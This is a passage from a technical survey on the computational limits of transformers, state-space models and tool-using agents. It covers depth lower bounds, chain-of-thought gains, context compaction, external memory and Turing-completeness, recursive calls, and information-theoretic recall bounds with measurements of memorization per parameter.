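| One queue | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| Queues on two levels | 1,000 | 32,000,000 |
| Queues on two levels, 32 loops per token | 32 | 1,000,000 |

These figures leave out constant factors, which could be large. The last row also leaves out the 32-fold increase in computation per token and the work of loading the input into the cache, which the construction assumes has already been done. The state is no smaller even though the window has only 32 positions, because the cache holds separate entries for each loop, and together they store all 1,000 cells. Counting only the visible tokens would miss most of the memory and underestimate the serial computation between written tokens, which affects how well a person can follow the reasoning.

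### Turning a depth limit into a length

Unlike the TC0 bound, another depth limit can be turned into a length. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) studied a task they call L-sequential function composition, a chain of lookups in several tables. Each lookup needs the result of the one before, as in finding someone's mother, then her employer, then the employer's address. The prompt lists the tables in reverse order, with the table for the last lookup first. In a decoder-only transformer, the type behind most language models, a position can receive information only from earlier positions. The positions that hold the table for the last lookup therefore cannot receive the earlier results that determine which entry is needed.

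Their theorem is that a decoder-only transformer with L layers cannot solve this task whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)).

Here H is the number of attention heads per layer, d is how many numbers each head handles, p is the number of bits in each number, and n is the length of the prompt. The product H·d·p is roughly how many bits a position can collect in one layer. The proof treats each table as a player who may send only short messages, in one round per layer. It then shows that two versions of the last table produce the same messages but require different answers, much like the two strings that leave a small memory in the same state.

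This result does not depend on an unproven conjecture, unlike the claim that serial tasks lie outside TC0. It also shows, without such a conjecture, that written steps help, because a single layer can solve the task if it writes L intermediate results. Adding one more layer also makes the task solvable.

A model with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has H·d·p = 65,536, or 2^16. With one layer, the exponent 2^(−4) is 1/16, so the limit applies only if 2^16 ≤ n^(1/16). This requires n to be at least 2^256, about 10^77 tokens. With two layers, n must be at least 2^4096. Constant factors in the proof's table sizes increase these lengths slightly.

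This does not mean that one layer can manage the task up to 10^77 tokens. Peng and colleagues proved a sharper result for a single layer, which fails to compose two functions on a domain of n items when n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p. For the same network, the failure starts at about 5,300 items. At 10,000 items, their theorem guarantees a wrong answer on at least 17% of random cases. The two results differ so much because a lower bound only gives a length from which failure is certain, and a better proof can reduce that length. No comparable improvement has appeared for networks with many layers. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves the same kind of bound for models that mix ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute, but its hard prompts may be up to (H·d·p)^(4·16^L) tokens long, which is 2^1024 for one layer with the same H, d and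 p as above.

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated the threshold for real models. The prompt would need more than 10^(10^34) tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, and around 10^(10^78) for the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-32B. No prompt will ever be that long, so the theorem doesn't limit what these models can do in practice.

Kurtulush then tested both models and Llama-3.1-8B on five benchmarks, once with room to write out their reasoning and once with output limited to 32 to 256 tokens. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Qwen-2.5-32B went from 40% to 94% on GSM8K. The gain was between 0 and 4.6 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Results on HumanEval, a programming test, ranged from a gain of 23 points for the largest model to a loss of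 29 for the smallest. Accuracy without written reasoning also fell as problems required more steps, while accuracy with it stayed about level.

The effect on mathematics is large enough to leave little doubt that written steps help these models, but it is less clear whether a lack of depth explains it. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps and the models have at least 28 layers, so the failures probably come from what the networks learned to do in one pass, not from a proven limit on what they could do. The study is also small, with one author and three models of modest size from 2024. Its attempt to confirm which kind of computation each benchmark needs failed because a second model's labels often differed from the original ones.

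### From one pass to an agent

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue from the computational complexity of inference that language models cannot carry out computational or agentic tasks beyond a certain complexity or verify their accuracy. The premise is sound for a single pass, which performs a limited number of operations on a given prompt and so cannot complete a computation that takes more.

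But an agent makes a new pass for every token it writes, and the complexity of one pass doesn't limit the number of passes. With polynomially many written steps, a transformer can solve every problem in P. It can also verify any answer that a program could verify in polynomial time, including answers that are very hard to find. Kurtulush's GSM8K results are consistent with this. With the same weights, the model failed most of the problems under a 32-token limit and solved most of them without it.

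The argument becomes valid again if the number of passes is fixed. Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, with two operations for each, and has a budget of 100,000 tokens. It can perform at most 2 × 10^16 operations, far too few to try all 2^128 keys of a cipher. This is a weak reason to doubt agents in particular, because no other computer could try them all either. The budget matters more for long serial computations. Apart from the looped design, the constructions above write at least one token per machine step, so 100,000 tokens would not cover a run of a million steps. Anyone who claims that agents cannot do a task because a pass does too little computation should therefore specify the number of passes.

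### Whether a context that must be re-read is a state

Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, concludes that it is misleading to call a transformer's state unbounded, even if the model can attend to every token of a growing context. A recurrent network updates its state with each input, so the result is ready when needed. A transformer has to work out the current situation from the text alone on each pass, with the same number of layers however long the text has become.

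He considers tasks in which the number of steps that must happen in sequence grows in proportion to the input length. For a network with L layers, he posits a critical length at which the task needs more than c·L such steps, where the constant c depends on the task and the architecture. Beyond that length, the network can no longer represent the situation correctly. His main example is a coding agent that receives a stream of edits and command outputs, some with side effects that never appear on the screen.

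Keiblinger tested small networks on short programs in which each jump depends on the result of earlier instructions. On programs with up to 8 labels (possible targets for a jump), transformers with one to six layers got 59% to 68% of unseen programs right, where guessing gives about 50%. A single-layer LSTM got 97%. The transformers scored over 97% on their training programs, so they seem to have memorized those without learning the rule. On programs with up to 4 labels, an eight-layer transformer got only 68%, even with twice as many layers as labels. These results suggest that the problem was training more than a lack of depth.

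A second test is more relevant to the objection. A network had to track a position in a fixed maze, and for some moves it was not told whether a wall had blocked them. With 64 such moves, accuracy rose from 46% with one layer to 83% with four, while the one-layer LSTM reached 94%.

He also gave four commercial models from 2025 a series of edits to a file and asked for the final version, with reasoning set to the minimum. Accuracy fell as the number of edits grew, and it collapsed for all four when he removed the unchanged lines that normally surround each edit. He designed the test to prevent the models from writing out the intermediate states, which he acknowledges they could have done with enough chain of thought.

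That concession answers much of the objection. In Li and Wang's simulation, every pass does the same shallow task however long the context is. It looks up one token at a known distance and applies a table. The pass need not reconstruct the history, because earlier passes have already written down their results. So a growing context can serve as a growing state, provided the text contains the current state in a form a few layers can read.

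The objection does apply to unprocessed observations. If the window holds a thousand cup moves and the model must answer at once, it has to work out the final arrangement using only its layers. If it wrote down the arrangement after each move, the answer is in the last line. If it did not, it can still go through the moves in order before answering, as long as they are all in the window. This requires about a thousand written steps, which take time and use more of the window.

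Someone assessing a long-running agent therefore learns less from the size of its context than from what the agent has written there and how much time it has to catch up before it must act. A coding agent may not have to catch up at all. Keiblinger notes that if it has lost track of a file, it can print the file in full, which puts the current contents in the window as plain text.

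## What external memory, tools and recursive calls add

A coding agent that prints a file to see its current contents uses storage outside its context window. Such storage can change what a system is able to compute, even if the model and the length of its window stay the same. How much it changes depends on how the harness stores text and returns it to the model.

### A language model as a processor

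Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The external memory was a dictionary, a list of names with a stored value for each. The entry *op* holds the next prompt, and the entry *i* holds the position of the head on the tape of a simulated Turing machine. Each cell of the tape has its own entry, so the entry *42* holds the symbol in cell 42.

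The harness repeats a short cycle until *op* contains the word "halt":

1. It takes the prompt from *op* and replaces certain markers in it with values from the dictionary.
2. It sends the prompt to the model.
3. It searches the model's output for assignments, such as "store 0 in the current cell", and carries them out.

The searching and replacing use regular expressions, text patterns that a finite automaton can match. Only the dictionary can grow, and Schuurmans kept the operations this simple so that the harness could not supply the computing power by itself.

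The simulated machine is the small universal machine from the first section, with states A to O and tape symbols 0 and 1. Each state has its own prompt, which contains worked examples and a default instruction. For every state but one, the prompt also contains a conditional instruction that replaces the default if the current symbol is 1. Suppose the machine is in state A with its head on cell 42, which holds a 0. The machine's table requires it to write 0, move right and go to state B.

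- The harness looks up *i* and gets 42, then looks up *42* and gets 0. It puts this 0 into the condition, which now begins "if 0==1".
- The default instruction in prompt A is to store 0, add 1 to *i* and load prompt B. Since 0 does not equal 1, the model outputs this default.
- The harness stores 0 in cell 42, raises *i* to 43 and copies prompt B into *op*.

The model receives only the prompt for one state with one symbol filled in, not the tape or the position of the head. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for either symbol, so only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, and every output was correct. A dictionary that matches the Turing machine before a cycle therefore also matches it afterwards, so the 29 checks cover runs of any length.

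Schuurmans described the model's behavior as brittle. Some other models he tried did not work, and he could not get reliable answers when a condition included an "else". A newer model might not have these problems.

### Appending to a long string

The regular expressions still do some of the work for the model. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed both the regular expressions and the dictionary in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their harness keeps a single string. At each step it shows the model the first two symbols, appends the model's output to the end and deletes the first symbol. This design, called a Lag system, dates from 1963.

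In ordinary text generation, a new token comes right after the text the model has read, so the model reads it in the next pass. In a Lag system, the string can be much longer than the window, and the model reads a new symbol only after everything ahead of it has passed through the window. The part of the string outside the window serves as storage, so the 2024 design depends on a store that can grow even though it has no separate memory.

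The Post machine in the previous section also works with a queue, but its controller keeps a state from one step to the next. A Lag system has no controller, so its symbols must hold all the information, including the state. Each symbol combines a tape symbol, a machine state (or a blank) and a marker that helps to move the head. Schuurmans and colleagues needed 262 of these symbols and 2,027 rules to simulate the same fifteen-state machine. Each rule gives the output for one pair of neighboring symbols. They put the rules into a prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and checked that it applied every one correctly.

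The head takes far fewer steps to move left than to move right. Each step replaces the first of the two visible symbols according to the second, so information passes only from a symbol to its left neighbor. To reach the neighbor on the right, a marker has to travel left all the way around the queue, and finding the correct place to stop takes many such circuits. In a string of n symbols, a move left takes 2n steps and a move right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. With 1,000 symbols, a move left takes 2,000 steps and a move right takes 998 million, or 115 days at 100 steps per second.

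Only sixteen of the 2,027 rules output two symbols instead of one. Without them, each step would remove one symbol and add one, so the string would never get longer. The system could then simulate only Turing machines that stay within the cells their input occupies.

### What each context manager allows

Cui and colleagues used this difference to work out what a fixed system can compute under different context managers.

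With compaction, the context manager feeds the input into the window from left to right and stops for a summary whenever the window is full. A Turing machine can imitate this in one pass over the input, with enough tape for one window and the scratch work of one forward pass. The tape needed doesn't depend on the length of the input, so the system uses constant space and recognizes only regular languages. It therefore cannot compare two strings of arbitrary length.

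A better summarizer would not change this, because the proof depends only on the summary's length. A longer window or a larger model allows many more states, but the number is still finite.

Appending one token to the end of a long string gives more power. Each step removes one token and adds one, so the string stays at the input's length, n, and a Turing machine can simulate the system in linear space, meaning space proportional to n. Conversely, Cui and colleagues combined the Lag system with a proof that a transformer with a two-token window can implement any table of one-token outputs. Such a system can therefore compute everything that a Turing machine can in linear space. This includes comparing two strings, because the machine can mark off matching symbols one pair at a time.

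| Context manager | Storage outside the window | What a fixed system can compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drops the oldest text for good | None | At most constant space |
| Compaction | None, apart from unread input | At most constant space |
| Appends one token to a long string | As long as the input | Linear space |
| Appends up to two tokens to a long string | Can grow | Anything a Turing machine can |
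| Reads and writes an external memory | Can grow | Anything a Turing machine can |

The last two rows hold for a single system on inputs of every length, which the scaling-family proofs could not show.

### What a summary can carry

With a vocabulary of 2^17 tokens, a summary of 10,000 tokens carries at most 170,000 bits. A text of 20,000 random tokens holds 340,000 bits, so compaction into that summary will almost certainly lose some of it. There are 2^340,000 such texts and only 2^170,000 summaries, so at most one text in 2^170,000 can be recovered exactly. The summary could copy half of the tokens, but it would then have no room for the rest.

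Few documents are random, although logs and databases contain keys, checksums and identifiers that nearly are. Prose is more predictable. If it carries about 5 bits per token, 20,000 tokens hold 100,000 bits, which is below the ceiling for the summary. But a summary in ordinary prose would also carry only 5 bits per token, or 50,000 bits in total, so the exact wording would be lost unless the model wrote the summary in some dense code. This hardly matters for most purposes, because a summary is meant to keep the substance.

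An agent with a file system can avoid the loss by saving the 20,000 tokens, about 43 KB, to a file before compaction. The summary then only has to include the file's name.

Compaction doesn't limit a model on tasks that need little storage. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, studied a transformer that writes its reasoning in segments and starts each segment with only the summary of the one before. They proved that it can simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells. The simulation uses a number of tokens proportional to t plus the input length, and a context window proportional to s.

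This is consistent with the constant-space result because the window has to grow. The s cells include those that hold the input, so longer inputs require longer windows. The model's depth and width must also grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the largest s it must handle. The theorem therefore describes a family of systems that grow with s, and a system with a fixed window can simulate only a fixed amount of tape.

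Within these limits, summaries are much faster than a rolling window. For the previous section's run of a million steps on 1,000 cells, the single-queue construction needs about a billion tokens. Summaries need about a million, ignoring constant factors, because the model can record its steps as they happen and copy out the whole tape only about once every thousand steps.

The construction is also closer to real models than most earlier ones because it uses ordinary attention and rounds its numbers. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. They also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by systematic trial and error. Models that used summaries to keep the context short reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size without summaries failed beyond a certain context length. Making the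 models without summaries larger helped with longer contexts, but switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference.

### Tools for models with a fixed memory

State-space models have a running memory of fixed size, so external storage should matter even more for them. The Apple study *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proved a limit for any model with a finite set of states. The limit also applies to transformers whose layers all attend only to a fixed stretch of recent text.

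The limit concerns "long-form generation" tasks, in which the number of likely answers grows without bound as the problems get larger. More exactly, a task is long-form if, for some α between 0 and 1, the smallest set of answers that covers a share α of all cases grows without bound with problem size. Examples include adding two random n-digit numbers, sorting a list of n items and fixing n lines of code.

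The theorem is that beyond some problem size, a fixed-memory model gets at least a share 1 − α of the cases wrong, even with unlimited chain of thought. Once the model has read the problem, everything it writes depends only on its state and on any random choices. For given random choices, a state of B bits therefore allows at most 2^B different answers. If it takes more than 2^B answers to cover a share α of the cases, the model is right in less than that share.

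The small recurrent network in the first section had a state of 8,192 bits. Such a network would correctly add two random 2,470-digit numbers less than once in 8,000 attempts. Chain of thought does not help, because anything the network writes has to pass through the same memory before it can affect the answer.

A single tool call does not remove the limit. An agent might print all the files in a project at once, but after it has read them, the rest of its answer again depends only on its state. The limit disappears when the model can call tools repeatedly, with no cap on the number of calls, because it can then look something up, write part of the answer and look again.

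Malach and colleagues proved that a simple learning algorithm can learn any computable long-form task from suitable training examples if the model has a tool with a pointer that moves left or right over memory cells and can read or write them, like the head of a Turing machine. The learned method works on all larger problems, with an error rate as low as desired. The training examples are runs of a Turing machine that solves the task. That machine has a finite table of rules, so once the training data include most of them, longer problems involve almost no new rules.

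Two assumptions make the proof weaker than it sounds. Its learning algorithm matches strings against the training data, which is not how people train neural networks. And whoever prepares the examples must already have a procedure that solves the task.

The experiments used ordinary training, but most tasks still relied on hand-designed examples. The researchers gave each model a tool for rereading earlier text and trained it on small problems. The table shows the largest problems on which accuracy was above 5%, with the accuracy in brackets. Pythia is a family of open transformers from 2023. In the "logic graph" task, the model had to work out the output of a network of AND and OR operations, using a text search as its tool.

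| Task | Largest in training | Mamba | LSTM | Pythia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 5 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) | Did not extend |
| Multiplication by one digit | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 500 digits (100%) | 20 digits (79%) |
| Multiplication by two digits | 10 digits | 1,000 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Logic graph | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes (98%) | 1,000 nodes (100%) | 1,000 nodes (5%) |
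| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 12 disks (49%) | 8 disks (100%) | 8 disks (100%) |

On addition, networks that had no tool or could call it only once handled longer numbers poorly or not at all. The Tower of Hanoi was harder because each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length, from 255 moves for 8 disks to 4,095 for 12. The Mamba result for that puzzle is the best of ten training runs.

In a more realistic test, the models had to fix a program in which a variable failed to reach the function that needed it. The researchers trained versions of Mamba and Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters on about 100,000 runs from each of several coding agents, using programs of up to 16 functions. On small programs, Pythia did as well as Mamba or better. On larger ones, Mamba did better if it had learned from agents that ran the code, fixed a few files and ran it again. Mamba failed on large programs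 when it had learned from an agent that printed every file and then wrote all the changes.

One would expect this pattern from the theorems. But the failures don't show that the models ran out of memory, because both models were also working with programs and texts longer than any they had been trained on. For the same reason, the comparison is weak evidence of how a current transformer would do with the same tools.

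### Recursive calls

An agent can also get more working space by handing part of a task to a fresh copy of itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) analyzes a model with two operations. A call pauses the current context and opens a new one containing only a subtask. A return closes the new context and adds its answer, but not its reasoning, to the paused one. The new context can make calls of its own, so the harness may have to keep a long stack of contexts, but the model sees only the top one.

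Yang and colleagues call the length of the longest context the local space and the total length of all contexts in the stack the global space. They proved that a recursive model with local space proportional to S can solve every problem that a Turing machine can solve in time exp(O(S)), provided that S is at least the input length. A computation of T steps requires contexts long enough to hold the input plus a number of extra tokens proportional to log T.

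The model can use so few extra tokens because each context only has to identify one small part of the computation. For example, the model might need to find what a certain tape cell contains after step 1,000,000. The answer depends on that cell and its two neighbors after step 999,999, so the model makes three calls and combines the results. Each context needs room for a step number, a cell number and three short answers.

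This saves room in each context, but the stack in the example becomes a million contexts deep, and if every question leads to three more, the number of calls reaches 3^1,000,000. Saving answers for reuse would avoid most of the repetition, but the basic model has no place to save them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stack depth and the number of calls are both drawbacks. They also point out that recursion cannot make a context shorter than the input a call has to read.

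The depth of the calls makes a large difference. If the context is polynomial in the input length, the model can solve the following problems:

- **With no calls:** only problems in P, which take polynomial time.
- **With calls up to some fixed depth:** the problems in PSPACE, which take polynomial space. Summaries give the same power.
- **With calls of any depth:** the problems in EXPTIME, which take exponential time.

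Theorists believe each of these classes is larger than the one before. In this theory, then, an agent whose sub-agents cannot start their own sub-agents gains nothing over an agent that summarizes well. Yang and colleagues include Recursive Language Models, a 2025 design for reading very long inputs, among the agents with this limit.

Yang and colleagues also proved that more elaborate harnesses cannot do better with the same local space and depth. This is consistent with the result that a model with a read-write memory is Turing-complete, because their theorem limits what the harness may store for each call and assumes that every tool's output depends only on the current query. The dictionary in Schuurmans's design would exceed the storage limit, and a shared folder of files does not meet the assumption about tools, so the theorem does not cover agents that have either.

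Since S must be at least the input length, the main theorem describes a family of systems whose windows grow with the input. If the window stays fixed and the system reads its input only once, recursion adds much less power. The system then has only finitely many possible contexts and can reach only the top of the stack, so it is a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack. It can check whether one string is the reverse of another by opening a call for each symbol of the first and closing one for each symbol of the second, but it cannot check whether two strings are equal.

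Recursion also helped in practice. Yang and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to reproduce a solver's search through Go positions on a 4×4 board. On searches longer than those in training, it reproduced 38.5% with recursive calls, 5.6% with a method that erases finished reasoning and keeps summaries, and 1% with plain chain of thought. On positions like those in training, the longest context was 54 tokens with recursion and 16,356 with chain of thought.

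They also fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters to decide whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Its accuracy was 98% on easy problems and 64% on problems harder than any in its training, where guessing gives 50%. Much larger models scored between 46% and 53% on the hard problems, but they were only prompted, not trained for the task, so the comparison is weak evidence about recursion itself.

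### Whether the tool does the computing

A system whose context manager can run Python programs is Turing-complete whatever model it contains. One could object that the tools, not the model, make such a system Turing-complete, and the same objection applies to Schuurmans's designs. A 29-entry table could replace the model in the first design, and a 2,027-entry table could replace it in the second, so neither result is evidence that the model is good at reasoning.

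A claim that an agent cannot do something is usually about the agent as people deploy it. Suppose a user asks an agent whether two files of a million tokens each are identical. The agent runs a comparison command, reads one line of output and answers correctly, though its context window never held either file. A proof that the model could not have compared the files within its own state is correct, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the agent cannot do the task.

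The model alone is the right thing to study if one wants to know what happens when an operator takes the tools away. The kind of tool also matters. A dictionary or a file only stores symbols, so the model has to carry out every step itself. Similarly, a computer's processor is finite-state and does the computing, while the memory chips store the data. A Python interpreter can carry out steps itself, which leaves the model to write the right program and interpret the result.

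### Reliability, training and cost

Turing-completeness leaves open what resources a task takes and whether a model can learn it, and Cui and colleagues ask theorists to state both.

Reliability is harder to achieve in longer runs. If each step has an independent one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, a run of a million steps has about a 37% chance of having none. Schuurmans avoided this problem because his model received only 29 distinct prompts and always gave the same output for each. An ordinary agent keeps receiving new text, so nobody can check every prompt in advance. Recursion helps in one respect, because returning from a subtask discards its reasoning, along with any mistakes that did not affect its answer, but a wrong answer still spreads to the contexts that use it.

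Brösamle and Eckstein note that transformers are hard to train on automaton tasks that they could in principle represent. Malach and colleagues succeeded with examples that already contained the right procedure. We can't tell from these results how often a model will find a good procedure for using its memory when nobody has shown it one.

The number of model calls a computation needs depends heavily on how the system reaches its storage. With the Lag system, one step of the Turing machine could take 998 million calls on a string of 1,000 symbols. With the dictionary, it takes one call, because the harness can access any cell directly. Even so, at one call per second, a run of a billion steps would last almost 32 years. An agent with a command line could write a program for the same job and run it on an ordinary processor within seconds.

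## Limits on recall from the number of stored bits

A system cannot return more information about its input than it stored, however it stores and retrieves text. This limit applies to transformers, state-space models and agents with files. Unlike the results on Turing-completeness, it gives a numerical bound for any particular store and set of facts.

### The recall bound

A system reads N independent facts, each consisting of b random bits, and is then asked about one of them, picked at random. The system keeps B bits, and it must set their values before it learns which fact the question is about.

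Bits also measure uncertainty. A fact that could be any of 2^b equally likely values has b bits of uncertainty, and what a state reveals about the fact is the average number of bits it removes from that uncertainty. The bound follows in three steps:

1. A state of B bits can reveal at most B bits about all the facts together.
2. Because the facts are independent, the amounts that the state reveals about each fact separately add up to no more than it reveals about all of them together. The average is therefore at most B/N bits per fact.
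3. Each fact started with b bits of uncertainty, so at least b − B/N bits remain on average. This equals b(1 − B/(Nb)), which is above zero whenever Nb exceeds B.

With 10,000 facts of 20 bits each, the system has 200,000 bits to remember. A state of 100,000 bits can hold at most 10 bits per fact on average, so the system loses an average of at least 10 bits per fact.

The second step would fail for related facts. If all 10,000 facts were the same, 20 bits of state would determine all of them. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) proves the step for independent facts. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the whole bound, which it calls the "Shannon wall". It treats the state as a message, as in the string comparison in the first section, except that the sender does not know which item the receiver will want.

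The error rate depends on which bits the system keeps. If it keeps 5,000 facts whole, it answers about half the questions correctly. If it keeps the first 10 bits of every fact, it has to guess the other 10 and is right about once in 1,024 attempts. Both methods lose an average of 10 bits per fact. For any method with that loss, Fano's inequality, a standard lower bound on errors, gives an error rate of at least (10 − 1)/20, or 45%, so keeping half the facts whole is close to the best possible.

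Repeating the whole list is much harder than answering one question. Jelassi and colleagues proved in 2024 that the chance of an exact copy is at most the number of states divided by the number of possible inputs. In the example, this limit is one in 2^100,000. Even a state just two bits too small produces an exact copy at most a quarter of the time.

### What counts toward the stored bits

The bound assumes that the question comes last. If it comes first, the system only has to remember which of the 10,000 facts to look for, which takes 14 bits, and then the 20 bits of the answer. Jelassi and colleagues tested both orders on small networks trained on strings of up to 30 tokens. The networks had to find a short sequence in a string and return the tokens after it. When the sequence came before the string, the state-space model Mamba and the LSTM solved the task even on longer strings. When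 it came afterwards, both did poorly on longer strings, while the transformers' performance declined only a little. An agent that knows what it is looking for before it reads a long log therefore needs far less memory than one that gets the question afterwards.

Any store that the system can read when it answers counts toward B, whether it is a running memory, a context window or a disk. The derivation requires only that the answer depend on the facts through whatever the system can consult at that point. Suppose an agent with a 100,000-bit state also saves the 10,000 facts to a file of 25 KB, or 200,000 bits. B is now 300,000, which exceeds Nb, so the bound no longer implies any loss, and the agent's perfect recall is consistent with it.

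All 200,000 bits of the file count toward the limit on recall, even if the agent reads only 20 of them for each question, because it can choose the right 20 only if all 200,000 are stored. Chen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for models that read a few selected entries from their memory. Such a model's selection depends only on the question and the memory's contents, so reading selectively cannot give it more information than the memory holds.

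B also includes the original document if the agent can open it again, because B measures what the agent's answer can draw on. The earlier count of a system's state measured what the system can write down, so it left out read-only archives, which nothing in the run can change.

### The impossibility triangle

Zhou turns the same inequality into a claim about three desirable properties of a model:

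- **Efficiency:** the cost of processing a token does not grow with the length of the text.
- **Compactness:** the size of the state does not grow with the length of the text.
- **Recall:** the number of facts the model can return accurately grows in proportion to the length of the text.

According to Zhou, a model can have any two of these but not all three. If a fact can take V values and an error rate of ε is allowed, an efficient model with q bits of state can return at most q/((1 − ε)·log₂V − 1) facts. With 100,000 bits of state, 20-bit facts (log₂V = 20) and a 10% error rate, the limit is 5,882 facts.

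Zhou considers three ways around the limit and rejects them all. The first is a state that expands only when the text is dense with information. Random facts are always dense, so any fixed cap on the average size of the state still limits recall. The second is to tolerate more errors. At an error rate of 50%, the limit in the example rises to 11,111 facts, but it still does not grow with the text. The third is external memory, which violates compactness if it counts as part of the state. If it does not count, Zhou argues, the work of searching it violates efficiency.

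The inequality is correct, but it does not support a triangle, because its proof uses only compactness and recall, not efficiency. A fixed-size state rules out full recall no matter how slow the model is. Zhou's example of a model with both compactness and recall rescans its input from storage that does not count as state. If such storage counts, as it does in the reply about external memory, the example fails. If it doesn't, a model could have all three properties by keeping its facts in an uncounted hash table, where finding an entry takes about the same time however many there are.

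The formula also has a smaller gap. Zhou claims that it covers every accuracy better than guessing, but with 32 possible values its denominator is positive only if the accuracy is above 20%. A sharper form of Fano's inequality would fix this.

Zhou's experiments barely test the limit. The sequences had at most 64 tokens, enough for about 20 key-value pairs, while the limit for a network with a 65,536-bit state was 18,724 pairs. The experiments are more informative about differences between networks. Three small networks all had 65,536-bit states, but on 32-token sequences one could return nine pairs with at least 90% accuracy, another three, and Mamba only one. Since the number of bits was the same, the differences must come from how the networks used their state and how well they trained.

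The paper by Chen and colleagues is stronger. They count every readable store, separate what they prove from what they conjecture, and report their failures. The results supported 11 of the 19 predictions they had fixed in advance, partly supported seven and contradicted one. In one test, a network with a state of 64 numbers read 128 facts of 8 bits each and got 99.4% of the answers wrong, about the rate for guessing. The network made no errors after the researchers added a layer that could attend to the whole text.

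This test does not confirm the bound's numerical value either. The facts amount to 1,024 bits, which 64 numbers of 16 bits each could hold. Chen and colleagues estimate that the trained networks stored only about 0.39 bits in each number, so this network failed far below its memory limit.

### Copying and lookup in trained models

The copying experiments of Jelassi and colleagues show the same gap between capacity and use. In one, they trained networks to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all.

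Much of the transformers' advantage comes from how they copy. To produce the next token, a transformer takes the last few tokens it has written, finds the same sequence in the input and copies the token that follows. Jelassi and colleagues tested this by planting repeated sequences in the strings. Accuracy began to fall once the repeats were five tokens long, which is consistent with the network matching about five tokens at a time. A model with a fixed state cannot use this method because it has no access to the original text.

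They also gave the pretrained models from the first section a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer did better than the largest Mamba, as it had when copying web text. Seventy ten-digit phone numbers contain about 2,300 bits, plus some for the names, and a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold 32,000 bits. The recall bound therefore can't explain why Mamba did worse.

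A variant of the web-text test does show that the amount of information affects accuracy. The models had to copy the same passages after the words had been shuffled. Shuffled text is harder to compress, so storing a copy takes more bits even though the number of words is the same. Accuracy fell for both kinds of model, but much more for Mamba, and the largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled 300-token passages correctly.

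Later hybrid models combine the two approaches, with some layers that attend to the whole text and others that keep a state of fixed size. In Zhou's four-layer networks, replacing one Mamba layer with an attention layer raised the number of pairs recalled from one to seven, and replacing two raised it to ten, the most that the test allowed. Large models also use this design. According to Chen and colleagues, 24 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, an open model with a million-token window whose weights became public in July 2026, are attention layers. They also cite work in which switching off the attention layers of deployed hybrids reduced retrieval to zero.

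These hybrids satisfy the bound because the memory of their attention layers grows with the text. Chen and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3 needs 22.9 GiB of cache for a million tokens, or about 24 KB per token. A token from a vocabulary of 2^17 carries about 2 bytes, so the cache is far larger than the bound requires. The extra space lets the model find any earlier token quickly and compare it with the current one.

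### Facts in the weights and facts in a table

Weights can also store facts, if the facts were in the training data. In that case the weights count toward B, and the limit depends on how many bits each parameter can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training transformers on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. A random string of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 holds 704 bits. If the trained network predicts the string well, a compression program that uses its predictions can store the string in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount the network has memorized. The researchers added strings until the total number of bits saved stopped rising.

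The amount of data the models memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the size of the weights but raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a parameter do not store data. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best weights.

Other measurements give lower values. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts that each appeared 1,000 times in training. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce this, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the method of Morris and colleagues on a different family of small transformers and gives about 0.8. The capacity of a parameter therefore depends on the network, the data and the training. At 0.8 to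 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 100 to 450 GB, compared with 2 TB for the weights. These totals are a long extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity on networks with at most 20 million parameters.

Even the higher figure leaves little room for exact text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 0.002 bits per training token. They found that once the text exceeds a network's capacity, the network memorizes less about individual passages and begins to learn patterns that hold for new text.

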